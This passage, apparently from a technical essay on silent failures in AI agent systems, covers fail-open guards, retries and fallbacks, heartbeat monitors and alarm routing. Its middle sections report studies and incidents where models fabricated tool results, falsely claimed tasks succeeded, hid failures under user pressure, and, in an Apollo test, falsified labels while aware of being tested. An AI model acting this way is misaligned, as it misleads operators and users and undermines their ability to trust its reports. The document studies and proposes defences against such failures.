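All eight jobs kept running without validation. The syntax checker reported no errors because it checked the shell scripts but could not check the Python code embedded in them. The operators had fixed the same mistake in one script two days earlier, but had not yet built a check for it elsewhere.

The problem with the guard was that it skipped the check on any error. A timeout may be temporary, so skipping one check because of it can be sensible, but a missing import will cause the same crash on every run until someone fixes the script. Yuan and colleagues saw overly broad handlers bring down entire clusters, and they recommend catching only the specific errors that a handler is meant for. If the guard had caught only timeouts, the missing import would have stopped the first job that ran.

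LiteLLM, software that gives programs a single way to call models from many companies, had a similar problem with its price list. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), LiteLLM downloads the list when it loads and uses a bundled copy if the download fails. On 27 January 2026, a stray bracket made the online list unreadable. Installations switched to their bundled copies without logging anything. Older copies lacked the newest models, so LiteLLM recorded the cost of calls to them as zero. Users noticed, and the developers removed the bracket after about 20 minutes.

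LiteLLM added an automatic check of the list, several tests, and a log warning when the fallback starts. The check should stop this particular mistake from recurring. The warning is a weaker fix, since Wu's component had also logged a message and still ran unfiltered for five days. The zero was also misleading, and a blank or "unknown" would have been more accurate.

### How retries and substitute models hide a decline

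Retries are useful because many faults last only a moment. They also keep a service looking healthy while it gets worse. Suppose a job allows three attempts at a model call, and the attempts fail independently.

| Share of single attempts that fail | Share of calls that fail after three attempts | Average attempts per call |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% | 1.01 |
| 20% | 0.8% | 1.24 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.75 |

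With retries, more than 99% of calls still succeed when the failure rate of single attempts rises from 1% to 20%, so someone who watches only finished jobs would hardly notice the change. The extra attempts use up time, money and quota, which can make the next failure happen sooner. When every attempt fails for the same reason, such as an expired login, retries only delay the error report.

Fallback models similarly hide a decline. In the 502 incident, the circuit breaker opened, which was an early sign that the system had only a spare provider left, with a limited free allowance. An alert at that point might have given the operator time to act before the digest failed.

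When a provider limits requests, OpenClaw makes up to 10 attempts and then may switch to another account or model. Its web interface shows a "Retrying" indicator during the wait and later hides the errors OpenClaw recovered from. This is reasonable for a conversation, but an operator also needs to know how often OpenClaw retries or switches. A simple measure is the share of jobs that succeeded on the first attempt with the intended model. In the table, this share falls from 99% to 80% while the final success rate barely changes.

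OpenClaw tells the user once when it switches to a fallback model and once when it switches back. This avoids repeated messages, but a user who misses the first notice gets no reminder while the fallback model is in use. In group conversations, OpenClaw records the switches but posts neither notice.

A fallback also needs limits. OpenClaw uses a substitute model only for the current turn and returns to the original for the next. Operators can give a scheduled job an empty list of fallbacks, so that it fails instead of running on a different model. OpenClaw also uses no fallback when a user has explicitly chosen a model. In Wu's example of the missing registry, the fallback would have needed a time limit as well. The component could have run unfiltered for an hour, say, and then stopped or alerted the operator.

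### When failing open is the right choice

Some checks matter less than the service they protect. In 2025, Google Cloud and several other Google products returned errors to customers after engineers added a new quota check. According to Google, the code that failed had never run during the gradual rollout (quoted in Willison, 2025). A quota check is meant to prevent overuse, so briefly letting some excess requests through would probably have done less harm than turning customers away. Similarly, calls to models kept working throughout the incident with LiteLLM's price list, and few customers would want their software to stop because a price was missing.

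The choice can be put in terms of expected costs. Let *b* be the share of items that the check would have rejected, *H* the harm from letting one of those through, and *C* the cost of blocking a good one. While the check is broken, failing open costs *bH* per item on average, and failing closed, which means blocking everything, costs (1 − *b*)*C*. Failing open is cheaper when

*bH* < (1 − *b*)*C*

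If the check would reject one digest in a hundred, failing open does less harm on average unless a bad digest is more than 99 times as harmful as a missing one.

This comparison assumes that both failures last equally long, which is unlikely because people notice when their digest stops arriving but not when it arrives unchecked. Suppose a stoppage lasts an hour, while unchecked output continues for five days, as in Wu's case. Failing open then affects 120 times as many items, and the threshold drops from 99 to about 0.8, so failing open would be the worse choice even if a bad digest did no more harm than a missing one. A guard that fails open therefore needs an alert more than one that fails closed does.

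The formula is also a poor guide to security checks, because an attacker who discovers that a check is off can send many more bad items, so *b* does not stay at its usual value. Failing closed makes sense for these checks and before irreversible actions, such as payments. The same product can continue after some failures and stop after others. OpenClaw switches to another model when one fails, but it refuses to run an agent whose login details are in an outdated file format until someone converts the file.

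There is often an option between these two. The runtime could deliver the digest with its email and calendar sections intact and replace the invoice section with a note that it could not check the invoices.

### Who receives a tool's error

In an agent system, the language model often handles tool failures, because the client is supposed to pass tool execution errors to it. Developers cannot always tell from the documentation which other errors the model will receive. According to the Model Context Protocol guide for TypeScript, the model never receives protocol errors, such as the error for calling an unknown tool, but the specification lets the client choose whether to pass them on.

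A tool can label parts of its result with an intended audience. The specification's examples use "user" and "assistant" (the model). The invoicing tool could therefore include a note labeled for the manager. But the label is optional, and neither example covers an operator who is not also the user.

Errors reach the operator mostly through channels outside the protocol. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision lets a tool's server send log messages only for requests that enable them, and marks the feature for eventual removal. It recommends OpenTelemetry instead, or the standard error stream, a text channel that programs use for diagnostics. This is sensible because many operators already collect both, but somebody still has to set up the alerts. The revision also documents how to attach OpenTelemetry's trace identifiers to a request. An operator could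 use these to connect a tool's failure to the job that called it, even if the programs in between had shortened the error message.

Research on agents has paid more attention to recovering from errors than to informing people about them. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies and identified 36 types of exception, from ambiguous goals to unavailable tools. It found that existing methods often do not trace an execution error back to the faulty reasoning that caused it, and have little support for escalation when a first attempt at recovery fails. For an unavailable tool, it lists retrying with increasing delays, switching to another server, or falling back on something like completing part of the plan or notifying the user. *SHIELDA* also proposes a framework that links errors to their causes and chooses a response, but tested it in only one case study, on an agent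 that writes code.

A better rule would be to send each error to the person or component that can fix it. A date in the wrong format should go to the model. A timeout should go to the runtime, which can retry, and then to the operator if retrying fails. An expired login should go straight to the operator, but also to the model, which would otherwise write the digest as if it had all the invoices.

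## How a language model turns an error into a plausible story

When a program swallows an error or strips out its cause, the result is usually a gap, such as a digest that never arrives or an alert that nobody can interpret. If a language model handles the next step, it may fill the gap by turning the error into believable but false output, which Wu calls "fail-plausible." This is harder to catch than silence because the output looks like a normal result.

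### The Hugging Face case

Wu's assistant ran a nightly job that looked for connections among about 290 saved notes. A model first picked out noteworthy points, which Wu calls signals, and then a model combined them into an analysis for the owner. One night the model invented a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the owner received a confident account of it.

The chain began with a malformed character in text the system had copied from the web. It was half of a two-part code used for some characters, and one half is invalid without the other.

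| Component | What it did | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Code that writes requests to the model | Stopped at the malformed character, leaving half a request | Writing only valid text |
| Adapter | Rejected the incomplete request with error 400, the standard code for a bad request | Screening out requests it cannot read |
| Logging function | Printed "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" | Telling developers what went wrong |
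| Calling script | Stored everything the first step printed as signals | Collecting the step's results |
| Model in the second step | Wrote an analysis around the error messages | Finding a theme that connects the signals |
| Delivery program | Sent the analysis to the owner | Delivering finished digests |

Wu suggests that the model generated a story about a platform crisis because that kind of story is the most likely to contain many error codes. This explanation is plausible, but Wu does not report testing it.

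According to Wu, every component behaved as designed. This is true of each one separately, although the paper elsewhere calls the logging a bug, and the first program could have checked that it had finished writing before it sent anything. The damage happened because the logging function printed messages for developers and the script treated them as data.

Command-line programs can prevent this by sending results to standard output and diagnostics to standard error, because a script that captures another program's output normally gets only standard output. Wu's logging function wrote its messages to standard output instead.

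```
before:
  log(message):  write message to standard output
  signals = everything the first step writes to standard output

after:
  log(message):  write message to standard error
```

In a shell script, the fix is to add `>&2`, which sends the error text to the diagnostic channel, so it never reaches the model. Wu's team also cleaned up malformed characters, changed how the software handles encoding errors and added a rule to the prompt, but Wu credits the redirection with breaking the chain. Cleaning up the characters would have removed only the trigger, and any other cause of a 400 error could still have produced a false story.

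### Three other incidents

In another incident, a watchdog sent the owner an alert, and the system saved it in the chat history as an ordinary message from the assistant. Thirty-six minutes later, the owner asked an unrelated question about the system's design. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told the owner to open the Mac's settings and give full disk access to cron, the program that starts scheduled jobs. Nothing in the situation called for widening cron's permissions.

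Weeks later, the investigation of the failed backup showed that cron's lack of disk access was a real problem elsewhere in the system. Wu still counts the advice as fabricated, because the model had no evidence for it at the time. This seems right, because a team that marks such answers as correct when they turn out to be useful will overestimate how much its agent knows.

The model invented the software release from accurate information. To enrich the evening digest, the system gave the model a list of that day's research papers related to the owner's project, but the prompt did not explain what the list was or why it was there. The model inferred that the project "must have shipped" and announced a community release. It gave a version number that existed only in the project's internal change log and made up a source for the claim.

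In the fourth incident, a weekly review, a fallback script produced the false output after the model call failed. The script filtered lines of text and output the leftover headings as the review. It also wrote `"llm": true` in the status file, as it did every time, so any program that read the file would treat the review as written by a model. Wu reports that the result passed casual inspection for weeks, although the paper's summary table says silences in this class last hours to days.

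### How often agents misreport a failed tool

Four incidents in one system cannot show how common the problem is. Several experiments from 2026 measure it by making tools fail on purpose.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. They forced the model to call the tool and made the tool's response unusable. Their main analysis covers 688 questions. When the model was instructed to base its answer on the tool's value, they classified 14.1% of its answers as dishonest. Nearly all of these stated a value that the tool's response could not support, and the rest gave a false reason for not answering. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed.

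| What the tool returned | Share of dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Status "ok", value redacted | 45.3% |
| Status "ok", value corrupted | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", value out of date | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", required field missing | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", empty result | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Status "error" (server error or timeout) | 0% |

The model reported failures that were explicit in the tool's response, but often did not report those it had to infer. The 14.1% is an average over equal numbers of eight kinds of failure, so a system with a different mix would have a different rate. The count also includes answers that merely repeat the damaged value, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!". Few readers would believe such an answer, so the top two rows may overstate how often a person would be fooled. A larger Gemini model graded the answers, and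 one person checked a sample of 30.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 longer tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, with nine kinds of fault. Of 2,100 runs, 45.6% ended in a correct answer, 37.1% in an honest failure and 17.3% in a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent stated as fact. The last figure ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

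Partial data was the most dangerous fault, with a fabrication rate of 38.3%. In one run, the tool returned half the rows of a table. The agent could still add up those rows, and it reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750. Sethi and colleagues found truncation the least dangerous of the hidden failures, but in their tests the cut came before the requested value, so the model had nothing to report.

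In a follow-up experiment, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, about 20% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. The digest's model gets a valid but empty result when the invoicing tool returns an empty list instead of reporting an expired login. The researchers conclude that the type of fault matters more than the choice of model, but their analysis supports this only weakly, since the fault explains about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%.

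An agent may claim success even when it can see an error. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had plainly failed, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test run. People scored the 3,600 replies. Without special instructions, the models made unsupported claims of success in 22.8% of replies.

Four-fifths of these tasks put the model under some pressure, which may explain why the results differ from the 0% that Sethi and colleagues found for visible errors. Some users insisted on one of a few fixed answers, and others wanted the failure concealed. The first three models tested had a false-success rate of 85% on the forced-choice tasks and near zero on neutral requests. Under this pressure, the rate was 34% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25% for GPT-5.6 Terra, both recent models, compared with 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. A scheduled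 prompt that requires the number of overdue invoices every morning may have a similar effect, although the study did not test this.

### False claims of a finished task

Agents also claim success after failures not caused by a broken tool. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what customer-service agents told simulated customers with what the database showed. In 616 of 9,876 runs (6%), across eight model families, the agent claimed success although the task had failed. These made up 36% of the failed runs, a share that ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

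Advani identified these claims by searching the agents' closing messages for phrases such as "has been processed". This search could therefore also count an agent that did issue a refund but got another part of the task wrong. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

False success made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Agents may make fewer false claims when the other party can check them. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the evidence comes from one domain with 15 false successes.

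A second benchmark, AppWorld, tests agents on tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping. Each agent records its own success or failure in a database, so the labels do not depend on its wording. Agents recorded a success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. Advani had to leave out two of the four agent designs because, like Wu's fallback script, they recorded a success every time they finished, whatever the outcome.

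Some agents invent the tool result itself. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) describes a test in which an agent has no suitable tool for a request. The agent may make up a tool, such as a clock function, and its output. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) measures fabrication in runs where the agent called no tool, and relates the fabrication to the design of the software around the model.

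A user's field report, yurukusa (2026), describes how this may happen in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When Claude Code runs several tool calls at once and one fails, it cancels the others, and their results come back empty or with a cancellation notice. Claude Opus 4.8 then sometimes wrote the output that successful calls might have returned. The report is anecdotal, but the mechanism resembles Wu's cases because the model receives something else where data should be.

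The evidence on whether step-by-step reasoning helps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Yet the worst model in Advani's customer-service data was one trained to reason, and it tended to use its reasoning to justify the claim that the action must have worked instead of checking. *The Reasoning Trap* also argues that training models to reason better makes them refer to made-up tools more often. Reasoning probably helps when agents use it to question the data, but they do not always use it that way.

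### False belief and deception

An agent that adds up only half the rows of a table is mistaken, while one that sees the tests crash and reports that they passed is closer to lying. Most of these studies grade only the agent's final message, which can look the same in both cases. Sethi and colleagues use "dishonest" to describe an answer, without implying anything about intent.

Kaynar and colleagues come closest to separating the two. They attribute most fabrication to "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts damaged data on first contact and bases an answer on it. In 91% of runs where a fault returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once, which suggests it hadn't noticed anything wrong.

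The effects of instructing agents to report missing data and never invent values fit this explanation. The instruction cut fabrication from 15% to 6% when the system had denied permission, an error the agent could see. With partial data, the rate went from 38% to 40%, because an instruction to be honest does not help an agent that has not noticed the problem. Silent ingestion cannot be the whole explanation, however, since agents without the instruction still fabricated 15% of the time after a denial of permission, which nobody could mistake for data.

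OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's latest flagship model, treats false reports as deception. One test counted false claims in coding tasks about completed actions, tool access, verification or background work. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made them four times as often as Astra. In another test, the search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke such behavior and left out its standard instructions for preventing it, so the results compare the two models but do not estimate how either behaves in ordinary use.

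The same report includes a clearer case of deception. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra and Sol a simulated research task that involved labeling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. When a person questioned it afterward, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim. Apollo cautions that Astra's low rate is weak evidence of good behavior, because the model often expressed awareness that it was being tested.

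Accounts of Anthropic's system cards describe similar behavior in everyday work but don't give rates. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the blogger thezvi, reports from that model's card that, among other failures, the model claimed to be watching proposed code changes when it was not and made up a verification. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), Anthropic found six recurring patterns, including skipping easy checks and presenting guesses as facts, in 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5.

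### Repairs

The repairs work best when applied in the order that error text travels toward the reader. The earlier repairs keep misleading material away from the model, while prompt rules depend on the model following them.

Diagnostic messages should stay out of data, and Wu's team now scans its whole codebase for any that go to standard output. Redirecting them is not quite enough, because a failed step then leaves an empty result, and agents in the payload experiment still fabricated about a fifth of the time when they received an empty result. The script should also check whether the step succeeded and, if it didn't, stop or pass on an explicit error.

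Tools can do the same. Sethi and colleagues propose turning hidden failures into explicit ones before they reach the model. They have not tested this, but the 0% rate for explicit errors is a good reason to try it. Partial data needs an extra check, because half a table may not show that the other half is missing. The tool could return the expected number of rows with the data, and the runtime could compare that number with the number of rows returned.

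Alerts should stay out of the chat history that the model reads. In Wu's system, every program that sends an alert now tags it, and the proxy removes tagged messages before the history reaches the model. The drawback is that if an owner replies "What does this mean?", the model won't have the alert in its history. A tool that looks up recent alerts on request would solve this without adding them to every conversation.

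Any text the system inserts into a prompt should carry a label stating its origin. Wu's system marks each source with one of five credibility levels. A label on the list of papers, such as "Published today by other researchers; not news about this project", would have addressed the exact inference that went wrong. The model may still ignore a label, since it is only more text in the prompt.

The system's status should come from the system and not from the model's prose. The code that called the model for Wu's weekly review knew that the call had failed, so it should have set the status:

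```
result = call_model(prompt)
status.llm = result.succeeded
```

In the invoice digest, the note about the unchecked invoices should likewise come from the runtime, whatever the model writes.

Code can also compare an agent's answer with what its tools returned. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that sends an answer back if none of its main figures appears in any tool's output, or if a simple total does not match the rows. When the final check used only code, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.4%. It did not fall for partial data, because a total calculated from half the rows still matches those rows. The full monitor, in which a second model also checked that the answer addressed the question, lowered the overall rate to 10.8%. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* mentions signed receipts for tool calls, which would expose a result that no tool had produced.

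An error message can also be wrong about the system's state. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that an operation may have succeeded even though the tool returned an error. An agent that retries without checking may record the same invoice twice. The paper recommends checking the actual state before retrying, which led to far fewer duplicates in its tests.

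Prompt rules come last, though some had large effects in experiments. The rates below measure slightly different things, so each is comparable only with the other rate in its row.

| Instruction added to the prompt | Study | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report unavailable data and never invent values | Kaynar and colleagues | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Disclose limitations and make no unsupported claims | Zhu and colleagues | 22.8% | 9.3% |
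| Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation, next action | Zhu and colleagues | 22.8% | 0.8% |
| Write "OK" or "FAILED" for the tool's result before answering | Sethi and colleagues | 14.1% | 0.9% |

The two most effective rules give the model a set place to report a failure. Sethi and colleagues think this is why their rule works. Instructions that required the model to verify the tool's response but named no way to report failure left 4.5% or 6.5% of answers dishonest, depending on the version. None of the standard prompts they reviewed from nine agent frameworks included instructions for handling a tool failure. Adding their rule to three of those prompts also helped, but less. With the CrewAI prompt, the rate of dishonest answers fell from 28.3% to 6.1%.

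Every task in both studies involved a failed tool, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. Neither study shows how often the rule makes an agent report a failure when the tool has worked, a gap that Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. A team should test this before adopting either rule, since false reports of failure would teach people to ignore the real ones.

The runtime can also read the "FAILED" line and alert the operator. The runtime should treat a missing line as a failure too, because answers without the line contained fabrications nearly half the time.

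Nine jobs share Wu's prompt rules, which have six levels, from a general ban on inventing facts to a list of exact phrases from past incidents, such as the wording of the invented release. At the higher levels, the model must also label the evidence for each claim that connects different fields as strong or weak. After these changes, the targeted patterns fell by 53% to 92% in one job.

That is a before-and-after measurement in a single job with no comparison group, and the team was making other repairs in the same period. The patterns were features of the writing, such as long causal chains and conclusions beginning with "therefore", so a model can stop using them and still be wrong. Tagged claims rose from none to about nine a day, which shows that the model followed the format but not that its tags were accurate.

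### Whether this is ordinary hallucination

One objection is that fail-plausible output is just hallucination, the established term for fluent but unsupported model output. Earlier research had also shown that models give confident answers from poor source material. Wu replies that most of this research treats hallucination as a property of the model. In the incidents, the model did what its training had prepared it to do, and the fault was in the system that gave it polluted input.

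The experiments support part of this reply. The same Gemini model's rate of dishonest answers was either 45% or zero, depending on what the tool returned. But the model matters too. When a tool stated that data was unavailable, Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in 33% of runs and DeepSeek-V4 never did. The Hugging Face story was based on plain error messages, which a different model might have recognized.

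Wu's four incidents also don't fit the definition equally well. The platform crisis and the repair instructions fit best. The invented release did not begin with an error, since the list of papers was accurate, so "hallucination" describes it well enough. The weekly review contained no model output, so "hallucination" is the wrong word for it. The lack of model output also contradicts Wu's statement that the model behaved as trained in all four cases.

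According to Advani, false success can count as a form of hallucination but has a different trigger, which is the agent's own tool results and the state of the system. The same is true of fail-plausible output. "Fail-plausible" describes a way an error reaches a reader and does not require a new kind of model behavior. The term is useful in postmortems because stopping at "the model hallucinated" will probably lead to another prompt rule, while tracing the false story to its source can lead engineers to the logging function that printed to the wrong channel.

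## When the monitor or the alarm route fails

Operators rely on monitors to catch failures that the rest of the system misses. But a monitor is also a program, and it often shares a machine, a network connection and passwords with the programs it watches. It can stop running, lack permission to read the data it needs, or send its alarm where nobody will see it.

### A job that never ran

*Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (Wu, 2026) describes a daily analysis job that Wu's team wrote, tested and deployed. The team marked the job as enabled in the registry, the file that lists every job the system should run. But nobody did the final manual step of adding it to crontab, the table cron uses to start jobs on schedule. The job missed two runs at 22:30, and the user noticed after 48 hours.

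A job that crashes usually leaves an error in a log, but this one left none because it never started. *Periodic Job Monitoring*, part of the software company GitLab's operations handbook, describes the same gap. GitLab's alerts for jobs that take too long only work if the job has started.

Wu names two other bugs that helped to hide the omission. A checking script searched for only one of the two warnings that signal a mismatch between the registry and crontab. The script that adds lines to crontab didn't check whether the change had succeeded, and it tested the number of lines with "less than" instead of requiring an exact match. If cron rejects a new line, the total stays the same, which could pass such a test. However, nobody had run that script for the missing job, so its bug may have mattered only when the team tried to add the line later.

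The repair is to compare the jobs that should be scheduled with the jobs that are:

```
declared = enabled jobs in the registry
observed = jobs in crontab
if either list could not be read:   result = "UNKNOWN"
else if declared == observed:       result = "MATCH"
else:                               alert(declared − observed, observed − declared)
```

Wu's team built a tool that makes this comparison during every audit, and extended the comparison to other parts of the system. In one audit, the tool found that only two of seven declared model providers were in use, because the other five had no access keys. The tool can't supply missing keys, so for providers it only raises an alert.

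A comparison of declared and actual state has to cover more than names. In a blog post of 7 April, Wu (2026) describes 22 differences between the two that four layers of checks had missed. The checks tested whether something existed but not whether it was correct. For example, the registry scheduled a digest of research papers for 08:00 and 20:00, but crontab still had an old schedule that ran it every three hours. The checks passed because the job was present, and the digest woke the owner at four in the morning.

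A correct schedule doesn't show that a job ran, so the operator also needs an alarm that goes off when an expected signal doesn't arrive. GitLab uses an outside service, Dead Man's Snitch, which gives each job its own web address and an expected interval. In the invoice example, the digest job could contact such an address when it finishes. If it normally finishes by 02:30 and the service allows 30 more minutes, an operator would hear about a missing digest at 03:00, four hours before the manager expects to read it.

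Some of these alarms would still miss a job that has never run. PromMSD (2023), a program that raises an alert when another monitor's regular signal stops, keeps no permanent record of which signals should arrive, so it can detect a missing signal only after receiving it once. A service like GitLab's can detect a job that has never run if someone sets up the address in advance, but a developer who forgets the crontab line may forget that too. Creating both the address and the crontab line automatically from the registry is safer.

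### A monitor that stopped

A malformed character took down the watchdog in Wu's system for seven days. The watchdog used awk, a standard text-processing tool, and the Mac version of awk stops on invalid text. The watchdog's script was set to quit at the first error, so it quit too. The Mac's old version of bash, a command language, had also disabled a watchdog's alarm about its own errors.

Wu's team repaired the self-alarm and added a heartbeat. The self-alarm can report what went wrong, but only while the watchdog is running. With the heartbeat, the watchdog regularly updates a file, and an independent job raises an alarm if the file gets too old, so the alarm works even when the watchdog has stopped.

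Suppose the watchdog updates the file every 5 minutes, and the operator allows a 10-minute grace period. The file may then be up to 15 minutes old. The independent job checks it every 10 minutes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The watchdog updates the file, then crashes |
| 02:05 | The next update is due but does not happen |
| 02:14 | The independent job finds a 14-minute-old file and does nothing |
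| 02:15 | The file passes the age limit |
| 02:24 | The independent job looks again and raises the alarm |

The alarm came 24 minutes after the crash, close to the longest possible delay:

worst-case delay = heartbeat interval + grace period + time between checks = 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 minutes

The shortest possible delay is 10 minutes, which happens if the watchdog crashes just before an update is due and the independent job checks the file as soon as it passes the limit. Delivering the alert adds time in both cases.

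An outside service that continuously tracks the deadline removes most of the last term. The documentation for the monitoring tool kwatch, *Heartbeat Monitor (dead man's switch)*, describes a feature that, once an operator turns it on, contacts an outside service every 300 seconds by default. If contact stops, the service alerts someone after a grace period. With a 10-minute grace period, the longest delay would be about 15 minutes.

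A shorter grace period speeds up detection but causes false alarms when the monitor is merely slow. If a busy night sometimes delays the monitor by 12 minutes, a 10-minute grace period will wake someone when nothing is wrong. A small team can choose a longer grace period, because the difference between an alarm after 25 minutes and one after 45 is small compared with seven days of silence.

A heartbeat shows only that the program reached the line that sends it. In the Azure incident that Huang and colleagues describe, heartbeats kept arriving from virtual machines that had lost their network connections. A watchdog should therefore update its file only after completing a full round of checks. Even that may not be enough, because a round could contain no checks. The Tor Project's planning note *prometheus self-monitoring* mentions the case of a monitoring server running with no configuration.

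A heartbeat can also test the route that alerts take. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts*, a lesson on the open-source monitoring system Prometheus, recommends an alert rule whose condition is always true, so the alert never stops firing. The alert passes through the same rule evaluation and delivery software as a real one. If it stops arriving, some part of that route has failed.

Something outside a monitoring system has to notice when that system stops working. *Alertmanager Watchdog monitoring with Nagios passive checks* (Daems, 2020) describes connecting an alert that fires constantly on a cluster of machines to a separate monitoring system. *Always Firing Alerts*, from the database company Yellowbrick, describes a similar alert that the software sends to a "null receiver", which discards it. This spares people a stream of pointless messages, but unless something else checks for the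 alert, nobody will find out when it stops.

The outside checker can fail too, and adding a second checker to watch it leaves the second one unwatched. If two monitors on different machines watch each other, a failure goes unnoticed only if both fail at about the same time. The checker could also send someone a short daily message, though that person has to notice when it doesn't come.

### A tool that was not allowed to look

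The 60-day backup failure involved an external drive and the error EPERM ("operation not permitted"). It happened because macOS, by default, denies programs started by cron full access to the disk. Wu's team also considered the drive's format, file ownership, access lists, interference from another program, locked snapshots and a loose connection, but none of these was the cause.

The same restriction applied to the tools the team used to investigate. One of them, lsof, lists the files that running programs have open. When macOS denied it access, lsof returned nothing, and the system recorded the result as "normal/empty". To someone who suspected another program was blocking the drive, an empty list would look like evidence that none was.

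Wu reports that data ruled out all six explanations, and all six did turn out to be wrong. But if the team ruled any of them out using data from a tool that could not access the disk, it had no good reason to do so at the time. The answer finally came from the operating system's log, which had recorded the denials.

The diagnostic programs now capture error messages separately from results and mark a denial as a finding in its own right. Like the summary of Wu's audit, a program that does this needs a third possible answer:

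```
run the tool, keeping its output and its error text apart
if the tool failed or was denied access:   result = "COULD NOT CHECK"
else if the output is empty:               result = "NOT FOUND"
else:                                      result = "FOUND"
```

A program needs to check for an error before it checks for output. A tool that can read only half the disk may return both, and a program that checked for output first would treat an incomplete list as complete. Some tools also skip whatever they cannot read and report no error. An operator can detect this by using the tool to look for something known to be there, such as a file created for the test. If the tool does not find it, its other empty results are not evidence that nothing is there.

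The invoice digest could fail this way even with a working login. If a change to the agent's account removed its access to overdue invoices, the invoicing service might return an empty list, and the digest would again show zero.

Wu credits the team with responding to each failed explanation by collecting a new kind of evidence, and "never by speculative code change". But the paper also describes a repair to file ownership that was meant to fix the same error and had no effect, which the team discovered because the number they were tracking did not change. "Never" therefore seems too strong, unless Wu does not count that repair as a code change. The advice to collect evidence is still sound, since a speculative repair would have left the tools just as unable to see the disk.

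### Alarms that share a failing part

The nine-hour outage was a failure of the gateway, the program that carries messages between the assistant and its owner's chat apps. Three alarms should have reported it, but each failed in a different way and so needed a different repair.

| Alarm | Why nobody heard it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the owner | A quiet-hours filter muted both channels, including the one for emergencies | Exempt emergency messages from the filter |
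| A regular check that the gateway was alive | It wrote a warning to the log and alerted nobody | Turn repeated warnings into an alert |
| A script that restarted the gateway | It reported success without testing the result | Send a test message through the gateway after restarting it |

The outage led Wu's team to the more general rule that an alarm must not depend on the thing it reports on. Alerts about the gateway now use a route that a gateway failure cannot take down. This rule alone would not have been enough that night, because a filter that covers every channel would mute the new route too.

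To see how much the shared filter matters, suppose that each of two routes independently fails 10% of the time for reasons other than the filter. Suppose also that quiet hours last eight hours a day and that alarms are equally likely at any hour.

| Arrangement | Share of alarms lost |
|---|---|
| One route, behind the filter | 40% |
| Two routes, both behind the filter | 34% |
| Two routes, one of them exempt from the filter | 4% |

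If both routes pass through the filter, the operator loses every alarm in quiet hours (33.3% of all alarms) and 1% of the rest, so the second route adds little unless it bypasses the filter. The 4% figure assumes that the two routes share nothing else.

To check that assumption, an operator can list everything each alarm needs, from the program that detects the fault to the phone that rings. The list should include the machine, its power supply, the internet connection, passwords, filters and the messaging company. Wu's assistant ran on a single computer, so a power cut would have silenced every alarm that started there. PromLabs gives the example of a whole organisation losing its internet connection. Failures like these can be reported only by a checker that runs somewhere else and raises an alarm when it stops receiving signals from the system.

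Messages can also go to the wrong address. On 8 April, the day before the record of 22 incidents begins, Wu learned that three jobs had been sending messages to a placeholder phone number for three days. Their lines in crontab lacked a prefix that loads the system's settings, including the owner's real number. One of the jobs was the watchdog, which is meant to report trouble with other jobs. The logs contained no errors, and the failure was discovered when a user asked why no paper notifications had arrived.

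A search of the system's scripts then found 51 places where a script discarded any error from sending a message. Logging those errors is worthwhile, but it might not reveal a wrong number, because the messaging service may accept a message to a number that belongs to nobody or to somebody else. Wu concludes that checking whether a message has served its purpose requires feedback from outside the system, such as a user confirming receipt. A separate check of a week of logs and the outgoing message queue found six Discord channels that had received no messages that week. This warning sign is easy to detect because it requires only counting deliveries.

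### A file that silenced the assistant

Wu's assistant gave no visible reply to any message for 13 hours because of a file it had written itself. After handling an alert, it wrote in its notes that the task was complete and saved them as `HEARTBEAT.md`, a name OpenClaw reserved for a control file.

OpenClaw uses "heartbeat" differently, to mean a scheduled turn in which the agent checks whether anything needs the user's attention. OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template* tells users to list what to check in the file, or to skip the model calls by leaving it empty or with only comments. The third-party guide *OpenClaw Heartbeats*, from OpenClaw Playbook, quotes an earlier default prompt that told the agent to follow the file strictly and to reply `HEARTBEAT_OK` if nothing needed attention. OpenClaw then removed that phrase from the reply so that users would not receive a stream of needless messages.

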